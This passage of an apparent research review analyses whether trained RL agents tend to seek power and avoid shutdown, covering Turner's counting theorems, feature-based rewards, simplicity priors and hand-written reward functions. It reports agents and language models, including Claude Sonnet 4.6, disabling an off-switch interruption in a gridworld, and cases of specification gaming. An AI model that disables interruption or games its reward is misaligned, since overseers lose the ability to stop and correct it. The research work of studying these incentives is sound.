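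The other weakness is that a new state can be full of familiar features. A CoinRun level with a coin in the middle is an unseen state, yet it contains the same coin, walls and enemies as the training levels. The swap treats this state's reward as if it could be anything, but a network carries over what it has learned about those features. If designers trained an agent to comply with many kinds of shutdown request, a new kind might resemble the old ones closely enough that the agent would comply again, and the count leaves out this resemblance.

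When Krakovna and Kramar presented the result online, Turner objected to the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training. His example was a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner region. In other mazes, a compatible goal could just as well reward standing in the bottom left corner. Nearly all compatible goals would have nothing to do with the cheese or the top right there, but the trained mouse tended to go to the top right and sometimes went for the cheese. Turner had predicted this from the idea that agents come to pursue obvious correlates of past reward. Krakovna agreed that the compatible set can't generally be used to predict what an agent will do in new situations. She argued that it can still be used to predict power-seeking, which she expected to be useful for most of the goals an agent might learn.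 Turner also expects instrumental convergence in agents with such goals, but he denies that this theorem gives a valid argument for it.

They also disagreed about what it means to learn a goal. Turner doubted that networks contain a reward function that they maximise. Another participant replied that the theorem doesn't require one, because an agent can act optimally under a reward function without representing it. The CoinRun experiments provide some support for both views. The training method uses a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses moves. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. So the critic and the actor had learned different things, but the agent's behaviour was still consistent with a simple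 goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested these questions on a larger scale. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and retrained most of them on a second object. They then put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The training had not specified which of two objects to prefer, but the agents' choices were still largely predictable. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

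This supports the assumption that trained agents can have something like a goal in new situations, but it is strong evidence against that goal being drawn at random from the reward functions compatible with training. The agents preferred unseen objects that shared features, especially shape, with the ones they had learned to find. Under a randomly drawn reward function, this resemblance would make no difference. Features that earned reward in the first stage of training also kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. Brown and Young built a model that describes each agent with ten numbers. After they fitted it to agents trained on one object, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that left out the order of training did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than the features themselves.

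Their agents all used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and each had a single training run. Which features matter may also depend on the set-up. In an earlier maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it followed colour instead of shape. Designers can't yet predict an agent's goal from its reward function. But the evidence suggests that training favours goals built from prominent features of the rewarded situations, and a forecast of shutdown avoidance has to start from those goals. The chess robot argument may apply to some of these goals, because an agent that has learned to pursue keys can't collect any while it is off.

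### Where the optimum still matters

Part of Turner's original reply to Ngo still holds. One commenter on his 2022 essay agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but pointed out that gradient descent selects for policies that achieve a lot of reward. An agent that scores well in the situations training covers has to do most of what earns reward there, whatever its motives. The CoinRun agent reached the coin in training even though it was only trying to go right. If a written reward makes gathering resources the best strategy in the training environment, and training gets close to that strategy, the agent will gather resources.

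The update formula can't strengthen an action that the network never tries, however much reward it would bring. Turner gives the example of a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates its estimate of every state's value, would eventually send the agent to fetch the drug. A real learner never makes the trip, so the drug's reward has no effect on it. Similarly, an agent that never had the chance to resist shutdown during training won't necessarily learn to resist, even though resisting is optimal.

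If the agent has the chance to resist, and resisting raises its reward, the algorithm will tend to strengthen resistance each time the agent tries it. Designers can look for this danger by working out which behavior their reward function makes optimal in the training environment, without assuming that the agent will ever want the reward itself. They have reason to look early in training, because Brown and Young found that agents can keep valuing features that no longer earn reward.

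## How the answer depends on which objectives people could plausibly write

Someone who has a reward function can try to work out which policy is optimal under it. A general forecast about power-seeking also has to cover reward functions that nobody has written yet, so it depends on the plausible set, the objectives that people might write. The 2021 theorems count every way of shuffling rewards among states, most of which no designer would consider. In 2022, Turner worked out how a smaller plausible set affects the theorems.

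He started from the idea that people reward features of a situation. Pac-Man earns points for eating dots, a football program for scoring touchdowns, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. In each case, a short rule computes the reward from a few facts about the state. Most shuffled versions of these reward functions have no such rule, so a programmer would need to write a separate entry for every state, which is infeasible in an environment with a trillion states.

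The simplest feature-based reward is a weighted sum,

$$R(s)=\alpha_1 f_1(s)+\dots+\alpha_m f_m(s),$$

where each $f_j(s)$ measures one feature of state $s$ and the designer chooses the weights $\alpha_j$. It is now natural to shuffle the weights among the features instead of the rewards among the states. This gives a much smaller orbit, and the count can come out differently.

### Shapes and coordinates

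Turner illustrated this with a small grid. From the start, an agent can go left, where there are two squares, or right, where there are three. It can stay on any of them forever. One square on the left has a triangle and the other is plain. On the right, one square has a circle, one has a star and one is plain.

If every square can have its own reward, $n$ is 1, because the right side has room for only one separate copy of the pair on the left. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least half of each orbit favours going right, ties aside. The actual share is somewhat higher. If the five rewards all differ, the best one is on the right in three-fifths of the arrangements.

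Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent. Both plain squares are then worth 0, which leaves three weights. We can swap the triangle's weight with the circle's or the star's, so $n$ is 2 and the guarantee rises to two-thirds. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, the triangle gets the 3 in two of the six arrangements, and the agent goes right in the other four. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a plain square, and there is one on each side.

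The guarantee rose because of where the shapes were. Suppose the triangle and the circle were on the two left-hand squares, and the right had the star and two plain squares. The agent would then go left in four of the six arrangements of the same three weights, even though the right still has more squares. When reward depends on features, a larger set of states can be less attractive than a smaller one that contains more of the rewarded features.

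In another of Turner's examples, defining the reward over features removes the tendency. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are only two weights, and one of their two arrangements favours death, so the odds are even. A count over states could instead favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more, because there may be a thousand ways to go on living for every way to die. Even odds are still a poor forecast of the rewards people would write, because people have reasons for preferring one or the other. A game designer would usually reward being alive, while an engineer testing an off switch might reward being off.

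Turner also gave a condition under which a symmetry among states carries over to features, so that the original argument works for features too. The condition is that swapping the states and then reading the feature always gives the same answer as reading the feature and then swapping the labels. For example, if an agent is on the triangle square and that square is swapped with the circle square, the agent is now on a circle, so its feature is "circle". Reading the feature first gives "triangle", and swapping the labels then changes it to "circle" as well.

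The theorem can fail to apply even in a grid that looks symmetrical. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, so that $R=\alpha_1x+\alpha_2y$, and the agent starts at (0, 0). It can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) by going left, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) by going right. The two sides would be exactly balanced if every square had its own reward. But here the only possible swap is between the two coordinates, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), a square on neither side. Since no swap of features turns the left-hand options into the right-hand ones, the theorem doesn't apply.

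| Weights on $x$ and $y$ | Best on the left | Best on the right | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1 | 2 | Right |
| −1 and −1 | 2 | −1 | Left |
| 2 and −3 | 1 | 2 | Right |
| −3 and 2 | 3 | −1 | Left |

Going right is better exactly when $2\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ is positive. Two positive weights therefore always send the agent right, and two negative weights always send it left, even if the two weights are swapped. If designers would only write positive weights, we can be certain that the agent will go right without counting anything. If they are as likely to write negative weights as positive ones, the agent has no tendency in either direction.

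### When a smaller set of objectives keeps the guarantee

The general condition is about closure. Let $D$ be the plausible set, $A$ the smaller set of outcomes and $B$ the larger one, with $n$ swaps $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that turn objectives favouring $A$ into objectives favouring $B$. The $n$-fold guarantee survives inside $D$ if

$$u\in D \text{ and } u \text{ favours } A \;\Longrightarrow\; \phi_i u\in D\quad\text{for every } i.$$

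This is Turner and Tadepalli's requirement that permuted inputs must still be allowed, applied to the set of plausible objectives. They avoid the issue in the simplest version of their theorem by allowing every permutation.

In the three-ending Pac-Man game, adding or removing a single objective can change whether most plausible objectives favour survival, even though the environment stays the same. With rewards listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, suppose the only plausible objectives are (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). Only (10, 5, 0) favours death, and both of its partners are in the set, so two objectives favour survival and one favours death. If nobody would write (0, 5, 10), one objective favours each outcome. If people might write all three and also (10, 0, 5), whose partners are both missing, two objectives favour each outcome.

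Only objectives that favour $A$ need their partners. Adding plausible objectives that favour power can therefore never break the guarantee, but adding ones that favour shutdown can.

Item weights in Montezuma's Revenge meet the closure condition if people could plausibly write any positive weights, because swapping two positive weights leaves both positive. If designers would always give the key the largest weight because keys open doors, swapping its weight with the sword's would produce an objective nobody would write. The counting argument would then no longer give a reason to expect power-seeking, but there may be other reasons. In this example, a maximiser would still leave the first room to collect more items.

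Turner thought that people specify objectives in ways expressive enough for the closure condition to hold in the relevant cases. This seems too optimistic for rewards over whole states, because being able to express any shuffled version of Pac-Man's score in a programming language doesn't make anyone likely to write it. Turner's view is much more reasonable for weights on a short list of features, because a designer who would write one set of weights might well write another.

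### Gathering resources in StarCraft and Minecraft

Turner then considered two video games in which the reward is a weighted sum of resources. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, the reward depends on how much of each resource the agent has at the end. In Minecraft, it depends on how much iron ore and coal are in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days. He held the training method fixed, along with the opponent in StarCraft, and reasoned about what training would produce under different weights. He did not run the training.

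| Weights | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Training changes nothing, and the untrained agent soon loses | Training changes nothing, and the agent tends not to gain power |
| All negative | The agent gets rid of its resources and then has no reason to care whether it loses | The agent keeps ore and coal out of the chests and learns little else |
| At least one positive | The agent gathers as much as it can of a resource with a positive weight | The agent tends to stay alive, if training works well enough |

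Turner expected that if at least one weight is positive, no choice of weights would produce an agent that tends simply to die. The closure condition then holds automatically, because no objectives favour death and so there are none to match with partners. Turner conceded that people could have worked this out without the theory. The agent has to stay in the game to gather anything, which is the same reasoning as in the coffee and chess examples.

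The prediction for negative weights is less certain. In the discussion that followed, a commenter pointed out that an agent with a large stockpile might first cripple its opponent so that nobody could interfere while it used up its resources. It might also build more infrastructure to spend them faster. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but said that a StarCraft player starts with few resources and can get rid of them by building a unit or two. The sign of a weight therefore doesn't determine by itself whether an agent seeks power, because the agent may need considerable power to bring a quantity down to zero and keep it there.

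Another commenter gave a similar example from suicide chess, a variant in which players try to force their opponents to checkmate them. The first half of a game still looks much like ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position to force the opponent to do anything. This is a stronger kind of evidence than a count over shuffled rewards, because people wrote both sets of rules on purpose and control of the board helps under each.

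### Rewards for whole histories

An objective can also depend on everything that happens instead of on individual states. Whether the theorems then predict any tendency depends on whether the objective can take the agent's actions into account.

In a variant of one of Turner's examples, an agent controls a panel of four lamps for 50 steps. At each step it picks one of the 16 possible patterns, and the panel shows it. If the agent picks the all-dark pattern on the first step, it switches itself off. The panel then stays dark, a warning light comes on, and the agent's later picks have no effect. Picking the all-lit pattern first keeps the agent on. In both cases 49 picks remain, and there are $16^{49}$, or about $10^{59}$, ways to make them.

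| What the objective can depend on | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Guaranteed odds for staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action and observation | $10^{59}$ | $10^{59}$ | Even |
| Every observation, but no actions | 1 | $10^{59}$ | $10^{59}$ to 1 |
| Only the final panel | 1 | 16 | 16 to 1 |
| Only whether the agent is on | 1 | 1 | Even |

The odds are even in the top row because an objective can distinguish between picks that have no effect. For example, an objective might give a million points for switching off and then picking the same pattern 49 times, even though the panel stays dark throughout. Every such objective has a partner that gives the million points to a history in which the agent stays on, and vice versa, so equal numbers of variants favour each first move. Turner describes optimal behaviour for objectives like these as tending to look like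 random twitching.

If an objective ignores actions, it must give the same value to all $10^{59}$ histories after switching off, because they look identical. The swap that balanced the count would give them different values, and the resulting objective would depend on actions and fall outside the plausible set. Without that balance, plausible objectives again tend to favor staying on. In Turner's version, which has a 10,000-pixel image instead of four lamps, the odds in favor of staying on are $10^{196}$ to 1.

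Mentioning actions in an objective wouldn't solve the problem of power-seeking. If a robot earns 100 points for each cup of coffee it delivers and loses a point each time it moves its arm, its objective depends on actions, but it still can't deliver coffee while it is off. The even odds come from counting every objective that could depend on actions, and nearly all of those objectives give points for patterns that nobody cares about.

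A designer can easily write an objective over actions that doesn't reward power. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the 2021 paper, gave the examples of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. More generally, the designer can pick any policy and reward the agent whenever it does what the policy prescribes. But the designer then has to know in advance what the agent should do, and people usually give an agent a goal so that it can work that out itself.

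Chess programs show the counting effect in practice. A traditional program looks several moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. When programmers replaced these scores with random numbers, programs that searched deeper still consistently beat shallower ones, a result known as the Beal effect. A move that leads to many possible positions is more likely to lead to one with an extreme random score, so deep search favoured moves that kept more moves available. This mobility is also useful in real chess. A program that looks only one move ahead shows no such preference, because it compares just one position per move.

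### The unrolling objection

In an online discussion with Turner, a critic argued that differences in POWER between states can disappear when nothing important about the environment has changed. The critic's example adds to the state a log of every action the agent has taken. Because the log keeps growing, the agent can never return to an earlier state, and the states form a tree. If the agent always has the same number of actions, every state has the same number of branches, each leading to an identical tree. When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state then has the same POWER.

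A robot might have two buttons that do nothing once it is off. Without the log, "off" is a single state with a single reward, but with the log, "off after pressing the left button" and "off after pressing the right button" are different states, and each can have its own reward. The robot can keep choosing between them indefinitely, so being off has as much POWER as being on. Thorstad's Dreamland added harmless places for an agent to go, whereas the log adds nothing for the robot to do.

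Turner agreed that most reward functions over the new states wouldn't favour avoiding shutdown, but explained that they are different from the reward functions in the original environment. A reward function translated from the original environment into the new one ignores the log, so its optimal policy is the same as before. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only when one also counts the vast number of reward functions that depend on the log.

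The critic replied that a log would be a tiny part of a complex world, so its presence shouldn't affect what most goals favour. There may also be no need to add one, because if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present would usually be enough to work out every past action. A security camera could record the same information. Turner answered that a destroyed robot can no longer influence what a camera records, whereas the imagined log keeps recording choices that have no other effect.

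The critic is right that an equal count over detailed states is unreliable, but that doesn't make written objectives safe. The coffee robot's reward function ignores the log, so the robot has the same reason to stay on in both descriptions. Turner and the critic nearly agreed on this. Turner expected instrumental convergence to exist in practice because the goals people want to give agents are highly structured, and the critic suggested weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it.

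### When some objectives are likelier than others

Closure treats an objective as either plausible or not, but plausibility comes in degrees. The rule that the odds are at least $n$ to $k$, where $k$ is how many times likelier people are to write an objective that favours $A$ than any one of its partners, allows for this. The rule isn't one of Turner and Tadepalli's theorems, but it follows from their proof in a few lines. Let $p(u)$ be the probability that people write objective $u$, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the total probabilities of objectives that favour $A$ and $B$. By assumption, $p(\phi_iu)$ is at least $p(u)/k$. The partners all favour $B$ and no two are the same, so

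$$P_B\;\ge\;\sum_{u\text{ favours }A}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(\phi_i u)\;\ge\;\frac{n}{k}\,P_A.$$

When $n$ is 1,000, a $k$ of 10 guarantees odds of at least 100 to 1, as before, but a $k$ of 1,000,000 guarantees only 1 to 1,000, or a minimum probability of about 0.1%, ties aside. The true probability could still be 100%, as it would be if everyone wrote objectives that reward gathering resources. When $k$ is this large, we learn almost nothing from the count.

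The partners needn't all be equally unlikely. If people are at most $k_i$ times as likely to write an objective as its $i$-th partner, the same derivation gives odds of at least

$$\frac1{k_1}+\frac1{k_2}+\dots+\frac1{k_n}$$

to 1. Suppose three of the 1,000 partners are as likely as the original and the other 997 are a million times less likely. The guaranteed odds are then 3.001 to 1, and almost all of that comes from the three plausible partners. An enormous number of implausible variants adds almost nothing. For the weights on four kinds of item in Montezuma's Revenge, the three swaps with the key might be the only ones worth counting.

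### What a preference for simple objectives does to the count

If each additional bit in an objective's description makes people half as likely to write it, only about 20 extra bits are needed for $k$ to reach a million. A simplicity prior makes this assumption precise by giving each reward function a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

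In 2021, Turner proved a bound for priors that give more weight to reward functions with shorter programs. If a program computes a reward function that doesn't favour power, adding instructions that swap the states before computing the reward produces a program for one that does. If those instructions take $C$ bits, the power-seeking reward functions together have at least $2^{-C}$ times the weight of the others, or 1/32,768 for $C=15$. Turner considered this bound very loose because it counts only power-seeking objectives made by altering ones that don't favour power, and many power-seeking objectives have short programs of their own.

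It might seem that having many swaps would make up for the small factor. A rough calculation, which is not a published theorem, suggests otherwise. Suppose a program needs $c$ bits to describe the environment and generate a list of $n$ suitable swaps. It then needs about $\log_2 n$ more bits to say which swap to use. Each partner has about $2^{-c}/n$ times the original's weight, and there are $n$ of them, so their combined weight is

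$$n\times\frac{2^{-c}}{n}=2^{-c}$$

times that of the original. The number of swaps has cancelled out. With 1,000 swaps, for instance, it takes about 10 bits to pick one, which makes each partner about 1,000 times less likely. Some positions on the list have shorter names than others, but this can't rescue the argument. When no name is the beginning of another, the factors $2^{-\text{length}}$ add up to at most 1.

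Shah and another participant made much the same point in an online discussion of Turner's work. Shah suggested that the tendency would persist under a simplicity prior, because each harmless reward function has $N$ power-seeking partners that are only slightly more complex. The other participant objected that specifying one of $N$ partners also takes bits. Shah agreed and added a term for this, but still thought that power-seeking would at worst be a little less probable than the alternative. Shah withdrew the claim after the participant pointed out that the supposedly small constant has to cover a description of the whole environment and a test for suitable swaps. These would take far more than 100 bits even in a very simple case, and at 100 bits the guaranteed odds are already less than one in $10^{30}$.

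This removes the guarantee for shuffled states but not for feature weights, because swapping weights adds no bits. "Five points for a key and two for a sword" is exactly as long as "two points for a key and five for a sword". The partners are therefore as simple as the original, and a small $n$ can still give useful odds. The same holds for the triangle, circle and star, where $n$ is 2.

Simplicity is also an imperfect measure of what people would write. A reward of zero in every state is about as simple as possible, but it makes every policy optimal, so it is useless for training. A reward of 1 for a game-over screen is simpler than Pac-Man's real score, but few people would choose it. Designers want an agent that does something in particular, and will accept a longer reward function to get it. We can't tell from a reward function's length, or from how many shuffled versions it has, how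 often designers reward something that an agent can get more of by staying on. The best evidence is the reward functions they have already written.

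## What hand-written reward functions make optimal

Suppose an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse. The direct route takes 4 steps, but half the time someone uses an off-switch after step 2, which ends the episode. Another route takes 6 steps and lets the robot disable the switch on the way. Each step costs 1 point, and delivering the parcel pays $G$. The two routes are then worth

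$$\text{direct}=\tfrac12(G-4)+\tfrac12(-2)=\tfrac{G}{2}-3,\qquad \text{detour}=G-6.$$

The detour is better whenever $G$ is more than 6. At $G=50$, the direct route is worth 22 and the detour 44.

If every $G$ between −50 and 50 were equally likely, disabling the switch would be the better choice 44% of the time. But an engineer who wants parcels delivered won't choose a negative $G$. Among positive values, disabling the switch is better 88% of the time, and 100% of the time if the engineer always sets the reward for a delivery much higher than the penalty for the trip. Choosing the reward function deliberately can therefore raise the tendency to seek power as well as lower it. In the earlier rule, where the odds of power-seeking are at least $n/k$ to 1, raising it corresponds to a $k$ below 1.

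Suppose the robot can also stay where it is without losing points. The direct route beats staying put only if $G$ is above 6, and then the detour is better still, so no value of $G$ makes the direct route the single best choice. If the detour took 8 steps, the direct route would be best for $G$ between 6 and 10, but an engineer who hadn't thought about the switch would have no reason to choose a value in that range. An engineer who had thought about it could subtract more than 22 points for disabling the switch when $G$ is 50, or try one of the more general proposals for removing the incentive to disable it.

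The result also depends on how often people use the switch. If they use it with probability $q$, the detour is better when $G$ exceeds $2+2/q$. This threshold is 22 when $q = 0.1$ and 202 when $q = 0.01$.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains a similar test. An agent has to walk through a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, and loses 1 point per step. On the way it crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. It can disable this mechanism by first stepping on a button. The shortest route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12, according to Gallego (2026), who reused the environment in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*.

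An agent that isn't frozen therefore earns 42 points on the short route and 38 via the button. A frozen agent loses a point per step and finishes with −100. The short route averages −29 points, so pressing the button raises the expected reward by 67. Much of this gap comes from penalizing the frozen agent for time it can't use. If freezing ended the episode instead, the short route would average between 17 and 21 points, which is still less than 38. But under the rule as written, pressing the button is best even if the goal gives no reward, because reaching the goal stops the losses.

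Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they scored safety only on episodes without an interruption, where the short route does better. They trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, on the same reward function. A2C learned to press the button, which was optimal under that function. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as theory had predicted. When the mechanism overrode Rainbow's move to the left with a move up, the researchers recorded the move as "up", so Rainbow never learned that going left could fail.

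Gallego later gave the same choice to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without training them in the grid. The prompt described the layout and the rules but didn't mention safety. Given only a fixed instruction to navigate efficiently, Claude consistently took the 12-step route through the button. It did the same when asked to reason step by step or to reflect on its past rewards. Gemini seldom pressed the button, but it averaged only about 14 points in uninterrupted episodes, so it often failed at the task. Gallego ran three random seeds per model.

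Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models with less information, giving them only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an almost perfect safety score because it failed to find the optimal policy. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, and when the tile froze it, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Its average reward was −1.6. With the 50-step limit used in this test, the short route should average −4, while the button route would have earned 38.

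### Details that reverse the answer

In the warehouse example, small changes to the reward or the rules can change which route is best. $G$ is 50 unless the table lists a different value.

| Change | Direct route | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 44 | Detour |
| Delivery pays 4 | −1 | −2 | Direct |
| Robot keeps losing points until step 100 after being switched off | −27 | 44 | Detour |
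| Each step earns 1 point instead of costing 1 | 28 | 56 | Detour |
| Episode ends after 5 steps | 22 | −5 | Direct |
| Discount rate of 0.8 per step | 10.4 | 12.7 | Detour |
| Discount rate of 0.7 per step | 6.5 | 5.5 | Direct |

Step penalties can make shutdown attractive. If a delivery is worth 4 and the robot has to do the job, it prefers the route on which someone may switch it off, because that saves it two steps half the time. More generally, Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that gets 0 for being switched off has a reason to stay on when it expects a positive total reward from continuing, and to switch itself off when it expects a negative one. Step penalties therefore favour shutdown only when they outweigh the reward the agent can still get.

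A bonus for each step has the opposite effect, and it can also stop the robot from doing its job. If an episode can last 100 steps, avoiding the switch and never making the delivery earns 100 points, while making the delivery after the detour earns only 56. A designer might still want this bonus in a game where the aim is to survive.

Short horizons and discounting both make the detour less useful, because its reward comes later. With a 5-step limit, the robot can't finish the detour. With discounting, the detour is worthwhile only if a reward keeps more than about half its value when delayed by two steps. Designers often use discount factors close to 1, such as the 0.99 that Leike and colleagues used in training, and at that level a two-step delay hardly reduces a reward's value.

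### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published reward functions for driving often score acting above standing still, even when acting ends in a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on driving agents trained by reinforcement learning and examined ten in detail, usually by writing to their authors. For nine of the ten, it could compare a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher. A designer can easily write such a reward function by accident. For example, if a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, driving 500 metres and then crashing earns 400 points, while staying parked earns nothing.

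They also calculated how reliable a car would have to be before driving scored better than staying parked. The break-even chance of success, $p$, satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

If success is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −100, then $p$ is one half, and a car that crashes on every second trip scores the same as a parked one. To require 100,000 successful trips per crash, the designer would have to set the crash reward to −10 million. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scores higher than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States does. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

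Knox and colleagues discuss a possible defence of these low penalties. If the penalty for a collision is too large, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. They reply that designers could start with a better policy, or raise the penalty as the driving improves. But the defence explains why designers want the reward for the task to be large relative to the penalties for what can go wrong, and that choice made disabling the switch optimal in the warehouse. The driving rewards are only indirect evidence about shutdown, because neither case includes a person who might stop the car, and a small crash penalty gives the car little reason to protect itself.

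Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that the designer thinks will help. The rewarded behaviours include staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes and keeping away from other vehicles. These rewards can conflict with good driving, for instance when changing lanes would take the car away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. One team acknowledged that its racing car drove worse because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

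Eight teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by trial and error. Each team wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent and adjusted the weights or features until they liked the result. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature, and suggest that trial and error may be the reason, since designers would notice such a loophole and fix it. The same process could remove rewards that favour power. If a robot kept disabling its off-switch in tests, its engineers would probably change the reward. But if the robot could not reach a switch in the tests, they would see nothing wrong and keep the reward.

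### How experts design a reward for a small task

Trial and error also has weaknesses in tasks where the right behaviour is known. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 22 had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to train an agent in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

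Only 47% of participants wrote rewards that produced the right optimal policy for every placement of the food and water, though 83% succeeded when the two were in adjacent corners. Most had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and chosen numbers to match, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being fed and not thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it gets −1 for each hungry step back to the water.

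The agent in this example treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies two features that make an environment prone to this problem. The agent can't often visit the states with high reward, and some useful states that it can visit often have a true reward well below average. The water corner has the second feature, because drinking makes eating possible but doesn't itself reduce hunger. Overvaluing water makes the agent useless but not powerful. It might look like a simple case of resource-seeking, but the agent stores no water and gains no control over anything.

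The study also shows that the four numbers don't fully determine what the agent will learn. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions at discount rates of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and ranked them at each rate by how well the trained agents did at the real task. The three rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The discount rate that people choose to make training easier can therefore matter as much as the reward they write. In the warehouse example, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 makes disabling the switch optimal.

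The experiment used only one small environment, and people working on a product would have more than an hour. But the participants had a simple task and knew exactly how the researchers would measure success, so designers of more complicated rewards probably make such mistakes too.

### Faulty rewards and rewards that favour power

A reward function is faulty if its best policy isn't one the designer would want. It favours power if its best policy keeps the agent running, preserves the agent's options or gathers resources because doing so raises the total reward. Neither property implies the other.

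In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed reward functions for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave a feature the wrong weight, others measured the wrong thing, and one covered too small an area. Training on five of the nine led to worse results by the true measure. In four cases, behaviour changed abruptly as they made the neural network larger.

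In one traffic simulation, for instance, the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they control join a motorway, which slows other cars slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the slip road, which keeps motorway traffic moving but leaves the car's passengers stuck. The epidemic simulation left political cost out of the reward, and a larger network imposed social distancing earlier. This interfered more in people's lives, but the network gained no powers beyond those the designers had given it. None of the nine rewards involved an off-switch. Five out of nine is also not an estimate of how often real designers make mistakes, because Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be flawed.

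One reward function in their Riverraid experiments rewards the agent for keeping its plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, where nothing could hurt it. Apart from the bug, this reward function isn't faulty for favouring survival, since surviving is part of playing well.

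| Reward | Behaviour it allows or favours | Faulty? | Favours power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch gridworld | Disabling the interruption | Yes | Yes |
| Driving, cheap collisions | Driving to a certain crash | Yes | Not shown |
| Food and water, example above | Drinking indefinitely | Yes | No |
| Traffic, average speed | Blocking the car's own journey | Yes | No |
| Riverraid, survival with few shots | Surviving for longer | Only through a bug | Yes, within the game |

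Two other gridworlds by Leike and colleagues have flaws unrelated to power. In one, a boat should sail round a track, but it earns just as much by moving back and forth over a single arrow. In the other, an agent earns points for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. DeepMind (2020) calls exploiting such loopholes specification gaming, and attributes it to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

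The boat's reward gives equal totals to a useful policy and a useless one. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that a small extra reward can break such ties. It also analyses rewards that leave out part of what the designer wants, which is the mistake that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model. The reward in the off-switch gridworld is an example, because it leaves out the designer's wish to be able to interrupt the agent.

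Most of the recorded faults described here make an agent waste time, cheat a measurement or neglect something important, without giving it more control over its surroundings. This is some evidence against the idea that a mistake in a reward usually leads to power-seeking, but it is limited because an agent can't seize resources or resist an operator in a simulation that contains neither. The traffic reward could favour taking control of the slip road's barriers if the agent could reach them. Fixing a fault may not remove such an incentive. Even if the designer rewards short journeys instead of high speeds, switching off a good traffic controller would make journeys longer, so the reward could still favour preventing the shutdown.

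### Rewards written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write reward functions, and these contain familiar errors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a common failure in small grid tasks, called reward flooding, in which the rewards for individual steps outweigh the reward for finishing. In one task, with a key and a door, the model's reward function gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. If finishing earned 1 point and ended the episode, the agent could earn as much by taking 50 more steps forward instead.

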